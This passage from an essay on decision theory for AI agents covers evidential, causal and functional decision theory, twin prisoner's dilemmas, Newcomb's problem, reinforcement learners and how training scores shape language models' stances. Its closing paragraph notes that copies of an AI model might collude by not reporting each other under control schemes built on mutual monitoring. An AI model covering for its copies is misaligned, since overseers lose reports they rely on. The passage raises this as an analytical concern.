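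| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| System cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| System defects | 5 | 1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting because the system's choice doesn't affect the twin's, and defecting yields 2 more than cooperating if the twin cooperates and 1 more if the twin defects.

For EDT, let p be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the system, and suppose it is the same for both choices. Then

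cooperate: 3p,

defect: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better when 7p > 5, which means p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the system is certain that its twin will match it, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. Two evidential reasoners in this position therefore each receive 3, while two causal reasoners each receive 1. This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor.

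Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that have to find out that they are copies. Two agents play a game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy was drawn independently from the same pool. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

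The agents really are identical, so they make the same choice every time, and each match is evidence for the copy hypothesis. Suppose α is 10%, and the share of the pool that would have defected in every round so far roughly halves with each round. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds in favour of a copy are

0.10 : 0.90 × (1/2)^k.

These are 0.10 to 0.1125 after three rounds and 0.10 to about 0.056 after four, so the agents defect four times and then cooperate forever.

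But the halving eventually stops, because some strategies in the pool always defect. If these make up 2% of the pool and α is only 1%, the odds never favour a copy, and two identical agents defect forever. The outcome depends on the agents' prior beliefs, even though the facts are the same in both cases.

Meulemans and colleagues justify a large α by appeal to simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that any prior that weights universes by the length of their programs, as AIXI's does for environments, will link an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the rest of the world. This is a good reason for an agent to take the possibility of copies seriously, but it doesn't show how often the agents it meets will be copies. An agent that overestimates this will lose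 to agents that defect.

### Shared training

Exact copies are a special case. Meulemans and colleagues expect weaker similarities to be common, because many AI systems share a base model and different systems often arrive at similar solutions to the same task. In either case, the agents' choices have a common cause in the past, much as air pressure influences both barometer readings and storms.

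One might think that the only thing to measure is how often two such systems choose alike. An invented example shows that this isn't enough. Suppose that two copies of a language model play the dilemma with the payoffs in the table, and that each picks its answer partly at random. The shared training made them cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other. They then match in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

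of games, well above 5/7. But if a copy knows the 90% figure, its own choice tells it nothing more about its twin, which will cooperate with probability 0.9 either way. Cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 4.6, so EDT recommends defecting.

Now suppose that the copies don't know how their training turned out. It was equally likely to produce a model that cooperates 90% of the time or one that does so 10% of the time. The copies still match in 82% of games. But this time a copy that cooperates has evidence that it is the cooperative model, and therefore that its twin is too:

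P(twin cooperates | this copy cooperates) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

By the same reasoning, a copy that defects should expect its twin to defect with probability 0.82. Cooperating has an expected value of 2.46 and defecting has an expected value of 1.72, so EDT recommends cooperating.

The match rate is the same in both cases, but the advice differs because of what the copies know about themselves. In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, the agents within each universe choose independently given the history, so a choice is only ever informative because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. A model that could read records of its earlier games would soon learn its own rate of cooperation and lose its reason to cooperate, just as a smoker who notices her craving learns nothing more about her genes from lighting up. A deterministic program is different. It could read all of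 its own code and still not know what it will choose until it works through the reasoning, and its twin will reach the same answer.

In the second version of the game, the choice is also evidence about the past. Before choosing, the copy assigns a probability of 0.5 to its training having produced the cooperative model, and this rises to 0.9 if it cooperates. So the assumption that a deliberator learns nothing about the past from her own choice fails for an agent that is uncertain about its training. If the copy wanted to have been trained well, EDT would recommend cooperating even with no twin and nothing to win. That looks as misguided as quitting smoking in order to have been born without a gene.

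### Reasons for conditioning

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for having their agents condition on their actions instead of treating them as interventions. Conditioning makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it fits today's AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. Neither reason shows that conditioning is correct. Someone who accepts CDT will agree that pairs of evidential reasoners do well against each other, but still say that each would have received more by defecting. The second reason is about convenience, and a model that conditions on its actions just because it was trained to can fall into self-delusion.

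They also argue, on more principled grounds, that CDT is the right theory for an agent that is separate from the system it models. But an embedded agent's decision is part of how the universe unfolds, and nothing outside the universe changes its course. On their view, treating the decision as an intervention would therefore be artificial and would make the agent ignore evidence that its own choices provide.

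This treats Pearl's remark as a reason to give up interventions, but Myrvold's argument suggests that the conclusion is too quick. An agent's choice is not evidence about the rest of the world merely because the agent is part of it. A coin is part of the world too, and experimenters rightly treat its toss as an outside intervention because it is uncorrelated with whatever they are testing. The same is true of many decisions by embedded agents. The twin's case is different because the system's choice and its twin's have a common source.

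Even with a common source, a causalist can use the evidence to predict without using it to choose. Once the system has defected, she will agree that its twin has almost certainly defected too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that linked beliefs predict at least as well as separate ones, averaged over the universes in the agent's prior. This result supports having linked beliefs, but the dispute with causal decision theory is about whether to use them when choosing.

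Experience can't settle the dispute for the agent either. Suppose two agents have cooperated in every round. Both may believe that if one defected, the other would turn out to have defected as well. This fits everything they have seen, but so does the belief that the other would have kept cooperating, in which case defecting would earn a reward of 5. The convergence guarantee covers only what the agents actually do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in general environments, where agents also have to learn what earns rewards, *any* fixed way of behaving can be the best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. An embedded agent might even take any departure from its habits as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, and so never try anything else.

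The theory describes precisely how an agent that treats its acts as evidence would learn and behave, and explains when it would cooperate. It doesn't establish that agents should reason this way. A program that could choose its policy in advance, instead of one act at a time, would also face a different decision problem.

Another example from Meulemans and colleagues bears directly on perspectivalism. They give an ordinary agent, which treats its actions as interventions, the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. When it plays against another agent like itself, it also learns to cooperate, because it comes to believe that its cooperation *causes* the other's. This belief is false given the structure of the game, but everything the agent observes confirms it, and it leads to the same choices as the evidential agent's belief.

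Menzies and Price's theory defines causes by an agent's probabilities. On this theory the belief is not obviously false, because for an embedded agent, the twin's cooperation is more likely given the agent's own. Since the twins are alike, each choice would then cause the other. Most people would take this as an objection to the theory, because neither choice influences the other and both come from the same earlier training. A third-arrow theorist can explain the pattern with two arrows running forwards from that training. To conclude that neither choice causes the other, a perspectivalist has to add that an agent should treat its choice as independent of its own origins, and an agent that knows it has copies has reason to doubt that.

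## Should an agent treat its act, its policy or its decision procedure as what it sets?

If somebody has predicted or copied an agent, there are several places to draw the boundary between the agent and the world it acts on, and they lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose that a computer program faces the two boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and he studied the program yesterday before deciding whether to put the million in the opaque box. The program has a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. It arrived at that policy by running a decision procedure, the computation that works out what to do. The causal graph has two branches:

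output of the procedure → policy → act → money

policy → prediction → money

If the program treats its *act* as what it sets, it cuts the arrow from policy to act. The prediction doesn't change, so the program gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, which is what causal decision theory recommends. If the program treats its *policy* as what it sets, the arrow from policy to prediction remains. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, the same figures that evidential decision theory gave for the acts.

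Setting the *output of the procedure* gives the same figures, because the policy follows from the output. The two come apart if the predictor never looked at this program's policy and instead ran a second copy of the procedure on his own computer. The prediction then hangs from the output and not from the policy:

| What the program sets | Predictor examined its policy | Predictor ran a copy |
|---|---|---|
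| Its act | both boxes | both boxes |
| Its policy | one box | both boxes |
| The procedure's output | one box | one box |

Every arrow in these graphs runs forwards in time, so the case for taking one box doesn't need backward causation. A causal decision theorist will still object that the program is choosing today, and the predictor examined the policy that existed yesterday. She can agree that a programmer with access to the policy before the predictor arrived should have written a one-boxing policy, but she denies that the program should now choose as if it were that programmer.

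### Choosing what a computation outputs

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an agent should treat its decision procedure, rather than its act or policy, as what it sets. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on a physical fact about how her body behaves, while a follower of functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on a logical fact about how her decision function behaves. Her decision function is the mathematical rule that her reasoning carries out, and other things can carry out the same rule.

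If somebody types 7 × 8 into two pocket calculators, both show 56. Neither calculator affects the other, but the match isn't a coincidence, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic. In the same way, an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) regards its choice as the answer to a calculation, and expects the same answer wherever that calculation is performed, including on a predictor's computer the night before.

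Functional decision theory (FDT) differs from evidential decision theory (EDT). A gene that makes people smoke is correlated with smoking, but it doesn't run the smoker's decision procedure. FDT therefore recommends smoking even if the smoker can't feel the craving, whereas EDT recommends it only if the smoker can. FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

### If the answer had been different

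The main objection is that nobody knows what it means for a computation to have a different output. If a deterministic program returns "one box", that is a mathematical fact about the program, and supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. It's unclear what else we should change along with it. If a second program differs from the first only in one line that hardly ever matters, should we suppose that its output changes too? *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant's survey, mentions the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over its exact copies, but most of the reasoners an agent meets will only be roughly like it.

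Careless reasoning about such suppositions can lead an agent to a bad choice. In what Demski and Garrabrant call the five-and-ten problem, a program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and it decides by proving things about itself. Suppose it proves that it will take the $5. In ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so it can also prove that if it takes the $10 it will get nothing. It therefore takes the $5, which makes the first proof correct. Ramsey's deliberator avoids this error because she hasn't yet settled whether the first half of her "if" is true, but a program that can read its own code may not be protected in this way.

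MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the objection in terms of evidence. An EDT agent can watch similar agents and record how they fare. A CDT agent can use an experiment that assigns acts to similar agents at random, provided that the predictor can't foresee the assignment. Assigning policies at random before the predictor looks shows what a policy does. Nobody has described an experiment that changes what a computation outputs while leaving it the same computation, so FDT agents have no known way to gather the evidence they need.

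Defenders of FDT can fairly reply that hypotheticals are hard for everyone. *Functional Decision Theory* observes that philosophers have argued about how to carry out causal interventions since at least 1973, and Suzie's bets on the past showed that CDT has serious trouble of its own under determinism. But a causal decision theorist who is unsure about a drug can run a trial, and her difficulties are mostly confined to strange cases. FDT's difficulty arises whenever a copy is involved.

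Exact copies of an AI model allow a better reply. An engineer who edits the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) changes what every copy does, and she can observe the results. But her edit is an ordinary physical intervention on a common cause of the copies' behaviour. That helps her decide what to do, and leaves open whether a copy should reason as if it could edit the weights itself.

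### A node for every mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues try to state these differences in a single kind of graph. They give each variable a second node for its mechanism, which settles how the variable depends on its direct causes. A barometer's mechanism is the spring and dial that turn air pressure into a reading. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's way of predicting depends on that rule:

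decision rule → decision → money

decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → money

Without these nodes, a causal graph of the problem needs a vague "predisposition" that influences both the choice and the prediction.

Two questions then sort the decision theories. One is whether the agent works out the expected payoff by conditioning, by a physical intervention or by a logical one. The other is whether it picks an act in the light of what it has seen, or picks a whole rule without taking its observations into account. MacDermott and colleagues call the second option updateless. With U for utility, D for the decision and D̃ for the decision rule, the three best-known theories calculate

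EDT: E[U | D = d, observations],

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations],

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], in a graph whose arrows include logical dependence.

The question about observations matters if both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if he expects the agent to take just that box *on seeing it full*. An agent that sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both, and EDT and CDT agree that it should. But an agent with that rule will hardly ever see the million. The two rules are worth

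take both even when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000,

take one when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

The second agent takes the $1,000 if the other box is empty. An agent that follows EDT or CDT would gladly bind itself to the second rule in advance. An updateless agent follows the rule without binding itself first. This is hard to accept, because the agent gives up $1,000 when it can already see the million, and everything the sacrifice was supposed to secure has already happened.

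The two questions have six combinations of answers:

| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| FDT that uses observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT differ only in the last column. If intervening on a program's policy means changing what its own copy of the code compiled into, then its twin is unaffected and the program should defect. If it means changing how that code compiles everywhere, the twin changes too. Neither Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models nor physics determines which is right, because the two interventions are different operations.

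Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three columns without logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking gene. Updateless EDT may be the most useful response to the objection, but it loses FDT's explanation of why one-boxing is right. It also needs statistics on similar agents with different rules, which may not exist for a new kind of agent.

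*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that CDT and EDT both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. This seems unfair to CDT, because its followers can accept every arrow in MacDermott's graph. They dispute which node a chooser controls.

### Before the boxes were filled

The mechanism nodes also remove a loop. Suppose the predictor fills the transparent box if he simply expects the agent to take one box. An agent who decided to take one box only if the transparent box is empty would falsify every prediction. The act would depend on the prediction, and the prediction on the act. If the prediction depends on the agent's rule instead, the arrows no longer form a loop.

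Garrabrant's essay *Saving Time* (2021) starts from loops of this sort. In Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant wants to think of the decision as coming before the filling of the boxes, although it comes afterwards by the clock. Someone simulating every atom in the room would be right to put the filling first. But some of those atoms make up an agent, and Garrabrant thinks the agent shouldn't decide as though it were powerless.

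Garrabrant accepts the simple answer that there are two orders, one for the agent and one for physics, but doesn't think it goes far enough. Suppose that two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, suitably written programs both find the proof and cooperate. Each one's cooperation seems in some sense to bring about the other's, and giving each program its own order would hide this loop without explaining it.

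Garrabrant's proposal is to separate an abstract version of a thing from the detailed version:

abstract model of the act → filling of the boxes → the act itself

The same reasoning applies to ordinary planning. A person who packs an umbrella because of this afternoon's rain is responding to a model of the rain that she had this morning, not to the rain itself. With the two programs, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program runs.

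A decision can come before its prediction in a useful sense if "the decision" means the abstract pattern that the predictor worked from. This order is hard to draw in a causal graph. An abstract description is a function of the details, as "took one box" is a function of every movement of the agent's arm. In a causal graph, a variable that is a function of another goes downstream of it, so the arrow would run from the detailed act to the abstract one, which is the wrong way round. One can add an upstream copy of the abstract act, but then nothing in the graph explains why the two copies couldn't trade places. This problem partly motivated Garrabrant's factored sets. The essay openly sets aside the question of where such a "logical" time comes from and how anyone could learn it, which is the objection to FDT in another form.

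Price also separates the order that matters in deliberation from clock time. For him, "before" means earlier in the agent's own experience, and whatever she could find out before choosing is a fixture. His view is close to Garrabrant's when the box is opaque and nobody can open it in advance. The agent can't find out the contents before choosing, so Price's scheme doesn't require her to treat them as fixed, and on Garrabrant's view the abstract act came before them.

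Price and Garrabrant disagree about the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can see the million, so by Price's rule it is a fixture, and the agent can't secure it by choosing which boxes to take. On Garrabrant's picture, looking into the box doesn't change the order, because the predictor worked from the abstract act either way. An updateless agent in effect treats something it can already see as if it still depended on its decision. Price would presumably say that such an agent is no longer deliberating about what to do now, but about what sort of agent to be.

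Price's order also belongs to one deliberator, and creatures with the opposite orientation in time would have the opposite order. Garrabrant, by contrast, is looking for a structure that relates descriptions to each other, which an outsider could in principle discover. A third-arrow theorist needn't object to that structure, because all the causation involved still runs from past to future. The predictor's model of the act was a physical thing, such as notes or a state of his computer, and it existed yesterday because the agent's earlier state had influenced it.

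### What reinforcement learning settles on

Designing a learning algorithm involves a version of the same choice, though usually nobody makes it deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose engineers let a car choose at random each morning between a careful style and an aggressive one. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving gets better results. Then the company sells thousands of careful cars. People learn that these cars always give way, and start cutting in front of them.

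The random choice would have given the right answer about icy roads, because ice doesn't depend on a car's policy. Here it measures the effect of driving carefully for one day, but not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

Bell and colleagues studied standard learners that estimate the value of each act from experience and come to prefer the acts with the highest estimates. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability x, where x is the learner's own probability of taking one box. Then

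one box earns 10x,

both boxes earn 10x + 5,

and the policy as a whole earns x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x.

The best policy, always taking one box, earns 10. But at every x, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner shifts towards taking both and ends up earning 5.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a learner which chooses acts by their estimated value can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, provided it keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate. A policy is ratifiable if every act it might choose is best given that the agent has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing qualifies. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city with equal probability. A common type of learner, which nearly always takes whichever act currently looks best, can't mix evenly, so it never settles. In some problems,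 even a more flexible learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets near.

The result depends on what information the predictor has. Bell's predictor has the learner's probabilities but not the outcome of each random draw, so an exploratory act is like an unforeseen intervention. If the predictor instead foresees each act with a fixed accuracy of 99%, one-boxing will have paid far more on average in the learner's own records, and the learner will learn to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that unmodified learners chose the act with the highest expected utility in a Newcomb task. So the algorithm isn't causal or evidential by itself. Bell and colleagues note that a learner that assigns values to whole policies, rather than to acts, converges on the evidential answer.

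### What language models say

Language models can answer questions about the theories very accurately. The standard test is DTBench. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers, mostly about agents that face predictors or copies of themselves, and another 130 about a model's own attitudes. Random guessing would score 40% on the first set. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement on those questions.

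*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found in June 2025 that every model it tested would take one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested models from early 2026 and found that they would take one box and would also smoke in the smoking lesion problem. ("Thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability.) FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking, as does EDT with the tickle defence. In a comparison reported by *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which theory is correct.

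These answers show what the models endorse, which may not be how they act. The 2025 test included a few trials of the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, where models seemed less willing to cooperate than to take one box, although the two problems have the same structure. The attitude scores can also mislead. A discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes a question in which Alice has written a machine-learning program, and her assistant notices that it will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. DTBench counts this as an answer in favour of CDT, but a model might say no just because it doesn't think the matter is urgent. Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 departed from EDT and found only two where EDT gives a different answer from both its updateless version and FDT, so a high "EDT" score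 is little evidence of which of the three a model favours.

### What the score holds fixed

Alice's assistant had noticed something real. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* shows how a scoring rule can push a model towards CDT even if nobody meant it to. The experiment trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on dilemmas against a copy of itself. Cooperating costs a player one point and gives the copy two. If the model cooperates with probability x and its copy with probability y, the model's expected score is

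2y − x.

If y is held fixed, increasing x lowers the score. But the copy has the same weights as the model, so y always equals x, and the score equals x. The same training run could therefore raise or lower x, depending on whether the score holds y fixed.

The experiment held it fixed. For each problem it sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator then scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47, and each defector scores 24/15, or 1.6. Training reinforces the defectors' reasoning until all the answers defect and score 0, although 16 cooperators would have scored 1 each.

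After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from EDT to CDT and two the other way. Before training it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts. The set-up was deliberately artificial, and commercial developers are unlikely to train on anything so close to the twin's dilemma. But language models are commonly trained by comparing each answer with others sampled from the same model. Training with several agents could also push models towards CDT in the same way, more weakly but for much longer.

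A human or automated overseer who scores an agent's acts makes a similar choice. Oesterheld (2019) points out that the behavior of an agent that tries to please an overseer depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to judge acts. If the overseer scores choices in Newcomb's problem by what they cause, with the prediction held fixed, taking both boxes always gets the higher score. An agent that wants high scores will then take both boxes, even if its own decision theory is evidential.

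Whoever designs the training signal decides what the system treats as options and what it treats as fixtures, in Price's terms. Scoring single acts with everything else held fixed trains the system to treat its predictors and copies as fixtures. Scoring whole policies in an environment that responds to them trains it to treat the responses of its predictors and copies as something it partly determines. Designers make this choice when they decide what to compare, even if they have never heard of Newcomb's problem.

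Neither choice is safer in general. MacDermott and colleagues point out that several proposals for controlling AI systems rely on the systems to police and report each other. Copies that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma might also cooperate by not reporting each other. But the same disposition would help two copies that manage traffic for different cities, or negotiate for different companies, avoid a result that is worse for both. Anthropic evidently thinks the matter is worth checking, since its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes an evaluation of decision theory in the alignment assessment.
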